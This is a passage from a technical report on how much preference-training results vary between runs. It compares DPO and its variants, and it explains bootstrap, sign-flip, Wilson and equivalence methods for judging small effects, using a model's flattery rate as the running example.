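The judge also adds variation, and changing it can change the conclusion. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used several judges both to label pairs and to score the trained models. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons against the model they started from, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points.

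Repeating a run with a new seed changes the data order and the adapter's starting values but not the pairs, so it cannot show what results a different set of 200 pairs would have given.

### Why the draw of pairs matters more at a small dose

Some flattery pairs are more useful than others. The two responses in a pair may differ in little besides flattery, or they may differ mainly in length. In a large set the more and less useful pairs balance out, but a small set can easily contain too many of one kind.

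In the earlier calculation, the intended push grew in proportion to the number of pairs, n, and the random part only in proportion to √n. If the standard deviation between pairs is 2.5 times the average push, the standard deviation of the total is 2.5/√n times its average. More passes over the same pairs increase both together, so they don't reduce this ratio.

The table applies this to the one-parameter model of DPO, starting from a behaviour rate of 20%. It assumes the developer adjusts the number of passes so that the average gain in log-odds is 1.21 at every dose, which would raise the rate to 46%.

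| Distinct pairs | Spread as a share of the average push | Rates within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 31% to 61% |
| 50 | 35% | 35% to 56% |
| 200 | 18% | 40% to 51% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 43% to 48% |

The ratio of 2.5 is invented, so only the pattern matters. With identical settings, two developers could get very different results if each writes 25 pairs, but should get nearly the same results if each writes 1,000. The calculation assumes that developers choose their pairs independently. If one person writes all 1,000 with the same blind spot, the larger number doesn't correct for it.

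*Random Is Hard to Beat* shows how much the choice of pairs can matter in real training. Oh and colleagues used online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. They drew up to 10,000 prompts from public datasets and compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an automatic criterion. With Gemma 2B and one of the judges, random pairs lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Selected pairs raised it by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Some runs on random pairs had collapsed, so the average drop of 9.55 points isn't typical of either those runs or the others. The gap between the two methods was much smaller for stronger models.

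### The variance of a measured behaviour rate

A simple formula combines variation between runs with variation in the test. Suppose a developer trains k models and tests each on m prompts. Let p be the average behaviour rate that this recipe would produce over many runs, and s the standard deviation of the true rate between runs. The variance of the measured average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{km}$$

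The first term comes from training and the second from testing. More test prompts shrink only the second term.

For example, if the standard deviation between training runs is s = 5 percentage points, and a single run with a rate of p = 30% is tested on m = 200 prompts, the test contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 200 = 0.00105, or a standard deviation of 3.2 points. An interval calculated from the prompts alone is therefore about ±6 points (1.96 standard deviations). Training adds a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, which raises the total standard deviation to 6.0 points and the interval to ±12. With 2,000 test prompts, the interval from the prompts alone shrinks to ±2, but the interval that includes both sources of variation is still ±10.

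The table repeats the calculation for other values of s. The last column gives the chance that, when the same recipe is trained twice and each model is tested on 200 prompts, the model chosen beforehand scores at least 10 points higher than the other.

| s, in points | Interval with 200 prompts | Interval with 2,000 prompts | Chance of a false gain of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±6.4 | ±2.0 | 1% |
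| 2 | ±7.5 | ±4.4 | 3% |
| 5 | ±11.7 | ±10.0 | 12% |
| 10 | ±20.6 | ±19.7 | 25% |

The formula assumes that the k runs are independent, that the m answers within a run are independent, and that every run gets its own test prompts. Real experiments often break all three assumptions.

Runs that share the same 200 pairs are not independent samples of the effect of training on 200 pairs. Suppose the standard deviation of 5 points combines 4 from the draw of pairs and 3 from the seed (variances add, and 16 + 9 = 25). Five runs that each use newly collected pairs give an interval of ±5.2 points. Five runs on one set of pairs give ±8.7, because averaging over seeds doesn't reduce the variation from the draw. A developer who cares only about models trained on these particular pairs can leave that variation out of the standard deviation, but a claim about the effect of 200 pairs in general has to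 include it.

If the test prompts are rewordings of a few situations, the answers within a run are not independent. For example, 200 prompts about 20 novels provide less information than 200 prompts about different kinds of work.

Most researchers also give every model the same test prompts. If the set happens to contain many prompts that invite flattery, the rate rises in every run, and averaging the runs doesn't remove the error. Suppose half of the test variance comes from which prompts are in the set. With five runs on new pairs, sharing one set of prompts widens the interval from ±5.2 to ±6.6. But sharing prompts makes a comparison between two conditions more precise, because difficult prompts affect both conditions and their effects largely cancel. In the example with s = 5, the chance of a false 10-point gain falls from 12% to about 10%.

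### False gains from single runs

The 12% figure means that one comparison in eight would show a large gain where none exists. A conventional significance test on the same two runs offers little protection if it accounts only for variation among the test prompts. In such a test, a difference of 9 points or more would count as significant. The intended false alarm rate is 5%, but with s = 5 the actual rate is 29%. With 2,000 prompts per run it rises to 69%, because the larger test measures each model more precisely and so detects real differences between two models trained with the same recipe.

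*Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs with the same training objective, though they used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. Tests of how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls, but the effect was positive in two runs and negative in the other.

Making several comparisons makes a false gain more likely. If a developer tests one trained model on five behaviours that vary independently between runs, the chance that at least one appears to improve by 10 points is 47%. If the developer instead trains one model at each of five doses and compares them all with a single control run, the chance is about 33%, because comparisons that share a control tend to be right or wrong together. Testing several checkpoints of one run raises the chance even less, since neighbouring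 checkpoints have similar weights, but picking the best one still favours lucky measurements, as in the sonnet experiment by Feng and Yang.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose training raises a behaviour by 5 points, and a developer compares one trained run with one control run, again with s = 5 and 200 prompts. The difference between the runs has a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so a correct significance test requires a difference of at least 16.5 points. The comparison shows a significant increase only 9% of the time, and the measured increase then averages about 20 points, four times the true effect. About one in 17 significant results shows a decrease.

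With five runs per condition, the same effect reaches significance 26% of the time, and the measured effect in those cases averages just under 10 points, which is still an exaggeration but a smaller one. If developers publish only significant results, a reader who tries to reproduce a published gain from a small study should expect a smaller gain.

### Twenty versions of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports the most extensive set of repeated preference-training runs. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, including ORPO, SimPO and KTO, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at school mathematics problems, and Li scored each trained model by its accuracy on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K.

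Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The other methods' standard deviations ranged from 0.6 points for ORPO to 5.1 for AlphaPO. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, and SimPO the lowest, 38.2%.

If all the methods were equally good and the 19 comparisons were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance 62% of the time. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving a threshold of 0.0026. None of the 19 alternatives beat DPO by this standard. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 missed the threshold. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO.

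Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains, but the experiment could easily have missed useful ones. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. With a standard deviation of 2 points in each group, the difference would have to be about 4 points before the correction for multiple comparisons and nearly 7 after it. ORPO's lead may well be real, and its imitation term could account for the lead, since plain SFT also did better than DPO at this model size.

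#### Identical runs with different seeds

Because of a software fault, the component that shuffles the training data kept its own default seed, so the pairs stayed in the same order when the training seed changed. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models without an adapter, so nothing else could vary with the seed. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical in all five runs. It is unclear why the accuracy of these methods still differed between seeds, so the spreads from the 20-way comparison are weak evidence about variation in training.

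Li fixed the fault and retrained five of the methods with three seeds each. Before the fix, DPO had scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds, which looked like perfect stability. The three new DPO runs all scored lower, at 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. SimPO scored 43.44% before the fix and between 36.85% and 41.09% afterwards. Anyone repeating runs should check that the training losses differ between seeds before relying on the spread in scores.

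The new DPO runs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, less than the 1.4 that the variance formula predicts from the 1,319 test problems alone. The formula assumes new problems for each run, but every run answered the same ones, so differences in problem difficulty didn't add to the spread.

#### Rankings that reverse with model size

Li also compared SFT and four preference methods at different model sizes. The strict score requires the answer in the requested format, while the lenient score accepts a correct answer in other formats.

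| Method | 1.5 billion parameters, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

On the strict score, the order of the methods almost completely reverses between the smaller and larger models. Each of the larger model's scores in effect comes from a single run, because Li obtained them before fixing the fault. SFT's fall from first to last is probably real, since it trails SimPO by 9 points at the larger size, while repeated runs at the smaller size had standard deviations of at most about 2 points. The 2-point gap between SimPO and DPO could be due to chance.

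The reversal also depends on the scoring. SimPO comes fourth at the larger size on the lenient score, which means much of its lead came from formatting. So a ranking of methods from one small model is a poor guide to which method needs the fewest pairs on a larger one.

### Other repeated preference runs

Other studies report both smaller and larger spreads. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points for DPO over three seeds. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two KTO runs used the same pairs and SFT starting model but different seeds. On 200 questions that required a sequence of four events, one run answered 35.0% correctly and the other 41.5%. On questions with six events, both scored 14.5%.

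In the same study, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% over all the questions, but their scores on questions of a given length differed by up to 2 points. A developer who wants to know about one habit should measure how much that habit varies between runs, because it can vary even when the overall score is stable.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models on data that favoured one US political party in varying proportions, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The typical standard deviation across seeds in a model's agreement with that party's positions was between 0.012 and 0.076, or about 1 to 8 percentage points if the score is read as a share. Adding DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. The experiment varied the mix of data but not the amount, so it doesn't show whether training on less data gives less stable results.

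The claim that results vary more between runs with fewer preference pairs is based on sampling theory and evidence from SFT, because no published study appears to report how much DPO or ORPO results vary between runs at several dataset sizes.

### What repeated supervised runs show

*Phantom Gains* examined ways for a model to improve by training on its own answers, using SFT and adapters. In one method, Qwen3-8B attempted each problem eight times and was then trained on solutions that agreed with the most common answer. Xu and colleagues tested three seeds on the same 175 problems, and accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

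They sampled 128 answers to every problem, so chance in individual answers explains little of the difference between runs. The seed also affected which solutions the model wrote for its own training, so this method probably varies more than training on a fixed set of pairs. STaR, a similar method that keeps only solutions whose answer is known to be correct, varied less, with gains of 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points.

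Xu and colleagues also measured how many problems the model lost for each one it gained. In a single run of the majority-vote method, the test problems gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for this ratio, which suggests that gains clearly outnumbered losses. Across three seeds, the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, so the single-run interval understated the uncertainty by about a factor of three.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran into the same problem while using SFT to train models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing several new datasets to raise accuracy, then repeated one configuration, changing only the seed.

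| Seed | Accuracy | Answers missing the requested final line | Typical share of Greek in the reasoning | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 100% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 100% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 100% | 152 words |

The 7.7-point range between training runs was larger than any measured effect of data or training method, and it overturned five conclusions that had already been written down. The uncertainty calculated from the test items alone would have been only ±3.4 points.

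These runs used about 59,000 training examples, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee stable accuracy. Two of the three scores nearly agree and the third is much lower, which suggests that the recipe occasionally fails rather than showing ordinary scatter around an average. If so, a standard deviation describes the results poorly, and a developer may need several runs to see a failure.

Across the same three runs, the language of the reasoning didn't vary, but the rate of failing to give a final answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Because s differs between behaviours, a developer can't use the value from one behaviour for another.

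### The measured spreads together

The table lists the results for which individual scores or standard deviations are available. For groups of two or three runs, the standard deviations are calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Training | Measure | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO | Reasoning benchmarks | 3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
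| Li | DPO, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 3 | 0.7 |
| Li | KTO and SimPO, 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 3 each | 2.2 each |
| Li | DPO, 3 billion | GSM8K | 2 | 2.8 |
| *CaveBench* | KTO | Four-event questions | 2 | 4.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | SFT on correct answers | Change in mathematics accuracy | 3 | 0.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | SFT on majority answers | Change in mathematics accuracy | 3 | 3.5 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT | Accuracy in Greek | 3 | 4.4 |

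These estimates are very uncertain. With three runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation ranges from about half to six times the estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation.

The worked example uses 5 points, which is at the high end of the table, so its false-gain rate of 12% would be too high for a stable DPO run on a broad benchmark. The 12% may be realistic for measuring a behaviour rate after training on 200 pairs, because most rows in the table use far more training data, and a rate near 50% can shift by many points when the log-odds change slightly.

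### When one run is enough

A single run can be convincing when its effect is far larger than any plausible variation between runs. The Qwen model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 test questions before training, and their released models did so on about 98% after SFT. That change is too large to be due to chance for any reasonable value of s.

The flattery project could have a result of this kind if, for example, the starting model flatters on 60% of 200 prompts and a single trained model flatters on 20%. Only the trained model adds variation between runs, because the starting model needs no new training. The 40-point fall is about six standard deviations with s = 5, and still more than three and a half with s = 10. A fall from 60% to 52% would be only about one standard deviation with s = 5, so one run would not be enough to establish it.

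Smaller effects can also be detected if results vary little between training runs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to improve a model's descriptions of its own internal activations, and repeated the training with five seeds. The mean gain in its main score was 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so any one of the runs would probably have led to the same conclusion.

Even a gap of about a point can persist across seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared SimPO with a new method on Mistral 7B, using three seeds for each. The new method's lowest score was 33.89 and SimPO's highest was 33.01. This suggests that the new method is better but doesn't prove it, because if the two were equally good, all three of its runs would still score above all three SimPO runs one time in 20.

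A trend across several doses can be well supported even when each dose was run only once. Blank and colleagues ran each of six doses once, and sycophancy rose with every increase in dose. If dose had no effect and the runs varied independently, that exact order would occur once in 720 times. The trend is therefore much better supported than the difference between any two neighbouring doses.

A large effect in one run shows that training changed the model, but not that the same dose works reliably, which the definition of a threshold dose requires. If training on 200 flattery pairs succeeds two-thirds of the time, a single run will usually succeed, and three runs will all succeed about 30% of the time.

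## Confidence intervals from repeated seeds and the bootstrap

Repeated runs of the same recipe show how much results vary, and a developer can use that variation to calculate a confidence interval for the recipe's average effect. One method uses a formula based on the standard deviation between runs. Another, the bootstrap, resamples the observed data many times and measures how much the result changes. With three to five runs, the most that many projects can do, the two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether an effect exists.

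### Redrawing test prompts

Take the earlier example of a trained model that flattered on 96 of 200 test prompts, or 48%. The bootstrap gives an interval for this rate in five steps:

1. Record each of the 200 results as 1 for flattery or 0 for candour.
2. Draw 200 results at random from this list, putting each one back after drawing it. Some results will come up several times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
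3. Calculate the flattery rate in the redrawn list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 redrawn rates.
5. Sort the rates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining rates run from about 41% to 55%. This range is called a percentile interval. It assumes that the 200 prompts resemble the others the developer could have written, so the spread between redrawn lists approximates the spread between different test sets.

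For a simple rate, the usual formula gives the same interval as the bootstrap without resampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary when a test has many questions, unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Testing several training runs on the same prompts is a complicated sampling scheme.

If the prompts come in groups, such as 200 prompts about 20 novels, the developer should redraw whole groups. Miller measured how much grouping affects the standard error for Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. Allowing for the groups made the standard error three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

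### Redrawing training runs

Every redraw in the procedure above uses answers from the same trained model. The interval therefore addresses the question "Would this model score the same on other prompts?" A developer who asks "Would this recipe work again?" has to redraw training runs instead. This is the seed-clustered bootstrap:

1. For each of the k seeds, calculate the effect over all test prompts, such as the trained model's flattery rate minus the starting model's.
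2. Draw k seeds at random with replacement, keeping all the answers from a seed together.
3. Average the effects of the drawn seeds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 averages, and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%.

If every run answers the same number of prompts, this amounts to bootstrapping k numbers, however large the test set is.

Suppose five models trained with the same recipe flatter on 21%, 27%, 30%, 33% and 39% of 200 prompts. The average is 30%, and its interval depends heavily on the method:

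| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Redraw all 1,000 answers as if they were independent | 27.2% to 32.8% |
| Redraw the five runs | 24.6% to 35.4% |
| t interval from the five runs | 21.7% to 38.3% |

The first method, often called a flat bootstrap, ignores that the answers come from only five models. The 95% t interval is the average plus or minus a multiple of s/√k, where s is the standard deviation between runs and k is the number of runs. The multiplier is 1.96 with very many runs and 2.78 with five, because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

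The seed-clustered bootstrap correctly resamples whole runs, but it makes no such allowance. It also treats the five observed runs as the full set of possible runs, so it slightly underestimates the spread. If results follow a normal distribution, its "95%" interval contains the true average roughly 75% of the time with three runs, 85% with five and 90% with ten.

Redrawing runs also leaves out one source of uncertainty, the choice of prompts that all the runs shared. A crossed bootstrap includes it:

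1. Arrange the effects in a grid, with a row for each seed and a column for each prompt.
2. Draw k rows with replacement.
3. Separately, draw as many columns as there are prompts, also with replacement.
4. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet, counting a cell again each time its row or column comes up again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 10,000 averages, and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%.

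A crossed bootstrap applies the same drawn prompts to every drawn run, because a difficult prompt affected all the models in the real experiment. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a large reinforcement-learning study, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used t intervals over seeds as their primary intervals and a crossed bootstrap to check the main comparisons.

Redrawing runs covers variation in the training pairs only if the developer collected fresh pairs for each run.

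### One DPO experiment with three seeds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, report a small DPO experiment that shows how far these methods can diverge. They tested whether training is more effective on prompts where several automatic judges disagree about the answers. For each of three seeds, they trained one copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model on such prompts and another on the same amount of data from randomly chosen prompts. They then scored the models on 120 new prompts, using a judge that had played no part in training.

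The disagreement model scored higher each time, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023. In the table below, the t interval and the sign-flip test come from Afrin and Shihab, and the other three rows apply common methods to the same three differences.

| Method | Result | Evidence of an effect at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula, with a multiplier of 1.96 | 0.002 to 0.044 | Apparently yes |
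| Percentile bootstrap over seeds | 0.002 to 0.035 | Apparently yes |
| Bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap | 0.002 to 0.034 | Apparently yes |
| t interval, with a multiplier of 4.30 | −0.023 to 0.069 | No |
| Exact sign-flip test, two-sided | p = 0.25 | No |

The percentile interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ways to draw three seeds, and one of them picks the seed with the smallest difference three times. That draw has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that the method discards at each end, so it sets the lower limit. The seed with the largest difference sets the upper limit in the same way.

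With three seeds, the percentile interval excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign. If the choice of prompts had no effect and each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen 25% of the time, whereas a 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero only 5% of the time.

If all the observed differences are positive, any interval made from percentiles of redrawn averages lies entirely above zero, because no average of redrawn values can be lower than the lowest value. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap has the same limitation, since it only changes which percentiles form the interval, to adjust for bias and skew.

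#### The sign-flip test

A sign-flip test assumes that the two conditions are equally good, so each seed's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Three differences have eight possible combinations of signs, and the test compares the real average with the averages from all eight. In the DPO experiment, only "all positive" and "all negative" give an average as far from zero as the real one. The p-value is the share of combinations at least this extreme, which is 2/8, or 0.25.

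No result from three seeds can give a smaller two-sided p-value, however large the effect is. With k seeds, the smallest possible value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^k}$$

| Seeds | Smallest two-sided sign-flip p-value | Multiplier for a 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 2.57 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.26 |

A sign-flip test therefore needs at least six seeds to get below 0.05, and with six, every difference has to point the same way.

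A t interval can exclude zero with fewer seeds. If the third difference had been 0.030 instead of 0.002, the t interval would have been 0.026 to 0.039, while the sign-flip test would still have given a p-value of 0.25. The t interval is more sensitive because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which three values can't confirm. Close agreement between a few runs doesn't prove that the recipe is stable, as the one poor run in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning experiment showed.

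Afrin and Shihab also report a p-value of 0.41 from an analysis that pools the prompts from all three runs. They treat it as secondary because prompts answered by one trained model are repeated measurements of that model rather than separate training runs. Pooling usually makes a result look too certain. Here it gave a weaker result than the analysis by seed, so a developer can't assume that pooling always overstates certainty.

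With four seeds, the percentile interval no longer ends at the minimum and maximum, but it has a similar weakness. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, trained image detectors with four seeds and listed all 256 possible redraws. They note that an interval excluding zero shows only that these runs gave consistent results, not that the difference is significant in a wider population, since even four differences in the same direction can't reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided sign test.

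### A protocol that cannot pass with three seeds

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) combines several of these methods into a rule for judging small improvements. For each of several seeds, the developer trains both the old and new versions and records the difference. The new version counts as a significant improvement only if the BCa interval is entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives p < 0.05.

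Du tried the rule on image and text classifiers, not on preference training, with three seeds and six modifications meant to help a little. The rule rejected all six, although five of the six BCa intervals were above zero. In the clearest case, a text classifier improved by 1.03 points, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.20. For the same comparison, an ordinary t-test that ignored the pairing gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24, an estimate of the exact value of 0.25 from randomly sampled sign combinations.

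With three seeds, no modification could have passed, even one that raised accuracy by 50 points, so the rejections that Du presents as deliberate caution don't show whether the six gains were real. The rule also can't detect an effect of any size with five seeds, where Du expects it to start detecting moderate ones, because the smallest possible p-value is still 0.063. It needs at least six.

The experiment doesn't show how often the rule raises false alarms either. In its two comparisons with no real improvement, the old and new versions were identical and used the same seeds, so every difference was exactly zero. A useful test would have compared the same recipe under different seeds.

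The protocol's basic design still makes sense for a project that can run six or more seeds. With fewer, the developer can report each seed's difference and the t interval.

### Flat and clustered intervals in DPO

Sweeney (2026) directly compares flat and seed-clustered intervals for DPO in *Commutator Memory*. The study concerns the order of training data. A model trained on source A and then source B ends up with slightly different weights from one trained on B and then A. Sweeney calculated a correction to the weights that should turn the first model into the second, and measured what share of the gap in held-out loss it closed, with 1 meaning the whole gap.

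The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and six pairs of data sources from UltraFeedback. Each pair had ten trials under each of three seeds. The flat bootstrap resampled a pair's 30 trials individually, and the clustered bootstrap resampled whole seeds. The averages limit the influence of extreme trials.

| Data sources | Average share closed | Flat 95% interval | Seed-clustered 95% interval |
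|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA and FLAN | 0.675 | 0.561 to 0.767 | 0.425 to 0.772 |
| FalseQA and ShareGPT | 0.454 | 0.157 to 0.703 | 0.126 to 0.536 |
| FalseQA and UltraChat | 0.647 | 0.477 to 0.798 | −0.386 to 0.669 |
| FLAN and ShareGPT | 0.545 | 0.247 to 0.776 | −2.306 to 0.825 |
| FLAN and UltraChat | 0.720 | 0.645 to 0.788 | 0.455 to 0.754 |
| UltraChat and ShareGPT | 0.454 | 0.219 to 0.665 | −0.107 to 0.604 |

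All six flat intervals exclude zero, but only three of the clustered ones do. Clustering moves the lower limit for FLAN and ShareGPT from 0.247 to −2.306, probably because one seed had some very poor trials, which the flat bootstrap diluted among the other 20.

The clustered intervals aren't reliable either, because each is computed by resampling only three seeds. The clustered interval for FalseQA and ShareGPT is narrower than the flat one, even though it is supposed to include an additional source of variation. Sweeney therefore describes the clustered intervals as a guide to how much the results varied, not as formal tests.

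The correction probably works. When Sweeney combined the six pairs of sources, the clustered interval was 0.469 to 0.676, almost as narrow as the flat one, and random corrections of the same size closed almost none of the gap. The flat intervals were misleading mainly for individual pairs of sources, where they made three seeds look like 30 independent results. A developer who tests one set of flattery pairs has the same problem.

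### Paired differences

Comparisons become more precise when the two conditions share something that affects both. If X and Y are the results under the two conditions, the variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and low together, and it then reduces the variance of the difference. If the two variances are equal, the reduction equals the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this correlation, which looks like a slip in the arithmetic.)

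Pairing by prompt is almost always worthwhile and requires nothing extra. The analysis should then start from the difference on each prompt rather than from two separate intervals, because those intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly above zero.

Pairing by seed is less certain to help. Du argues that runs with the same seed share their starting weights and data order, so their results should be positively correlated. That is plausible when the two conditions use the same dataset. In a comparison of 50 and 200 flattery pairs, the same seed can give both runs the same starting adapter, but the data order can't match because the datasets differ, so the correlation may be close to zero.

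Pairing can also widen the interval if the correlation is low. With three seeds per condition, a paired t interval uses a multiplier of 4.30 because it estimates the variance from only three differences. An unpaired interval that assumes equal variances uses 2.78 because it estimates the variance from all six runs. The developer should choose between the two intervals before seeing the results, since choosing afterwards makes a false gain more likely.

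The starting model has no seed, so a comparison with it can be paired only by prompt.

### Small test sets and rates near 0% or 100%

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. For a rate p̂ measured on n prompts, the 95% interval is then

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

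Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Position* that tests often have too few questions to rely on the central limit theorem, and they advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred examples. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, choosing the true success rates so that they could check how often each interval contained them. With 100 questions, the theorem's nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller tests. Percentile bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and the standard errors that Miller recommends for grouped questions were too small when there were few data.

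The formula fails completely at the extremes. If a trained model flatters on none of 200 prompts, p̂ is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the developer had proved that the model never flatters. The bootstrap gives the same answer, because redrawing a list of zeros produces only zeros. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

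For 0 out of 200, the interval runs from 0% to 1.9%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every true rate is equally likely and then updates that assumption with the results. It gives almost the same range, with an upper limit of 1.8%.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal formula works for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. They disagree mainly about which method to use by default. Bowyer and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

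Their simulation favours the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, as that method assumes, which guaranteed its average accuracy. They also tried other distributions of true rates, and the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal ones. The Wilson interval makes no such assumption and also performed well. It is the safer default for a single flattery rate measured on 50 to 200 prompts, and it takes one line of code.

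Neither paper covers repeated training, but the warning about small samples matters even more there, because an experiment may have only three runs, while a test set usually has at least 50 prompts. In the DPO experiment with three seeds, the normal interval was entirely above zero, but the t interval, calculated from the same standard error, included zero.

The Wilson interval can also describe how often a recipe succeeds. Suppose the developer counts a run as successful if flattery falls by at least 20 points, and all three runs succeed. The interval for the success rate is 44% to 100%, so three good runs can't rule out a recipe that fails half the time. Five successes out of five raise the lower limit to 57%, and ten out of ten raise it to 72%.

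### Several comparisons at once

A developer who compares four doses with the starting model has four chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction that Li used for the 19 alternatives to DPO would require p < 0.0125 for each comparison. Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/4, the second with 0.05/3, the third with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05. It stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, and that comparison and all later ones count as non-significant.

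| Comparison | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant with Holm? | Significant with Bonferroni? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 pairs | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 pairs | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes | No |
| 100 pairs | 0.020 | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| 50 pairs | 0.060 | 0.05 | No | No |

These p-values are invented. In a real experiment, a sign-flip test could produce the first one only with nine or more seeds per dose. Getting below the first threshold of 0.0125 takes at least eight seeds, because the smallest possible p-value with seven is 0.016. Correcting for many comparisons therefore increases the number of seeds needed.

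Reducing the number of comparisons takes less compute than adding seeds. Singh and colleagues wrote down their main comparisons before each study, applied Holm's method to those, and labelled any later comparison exploratory. A developer could name one dose, one behaviour and one comparison model as the main test, and report the rest without claims of significance. Fitting a single curve to all the doses also avoids a separate test for each dose.

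### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Suppose an experiment with three seeds finds that 50 flattery pairs reduced flattery by 3 points, with a confidence interval from a 6-point increase to a 12-point reduction. The interval includes zero, but also a reduction large enough that users might well notice it. Reporting that "50 pairs have no effect" would be wrong, because the experiment was too imprecise to establish that.

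An equivalence test can support a claim that an effect is negligible. The developer first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, here 5 points in either direction. The developer then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a reduction of 5 points or more and the other to rule out an increase of 5 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the true effect probably lies between these limits. Checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits gives the same answer.

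With a 5-point margin, a 95% interval for the reduction in flattery can lead to four different conclusions:

| 95% interval for the reduction | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 7 to 15 points | A reduction large enough to matter |
| 1 to 4 points | A real reduction, but too small to matter |
| −3 to 2 points | No effect large enough to matter |
| −6 to 12 points | Unresolved |

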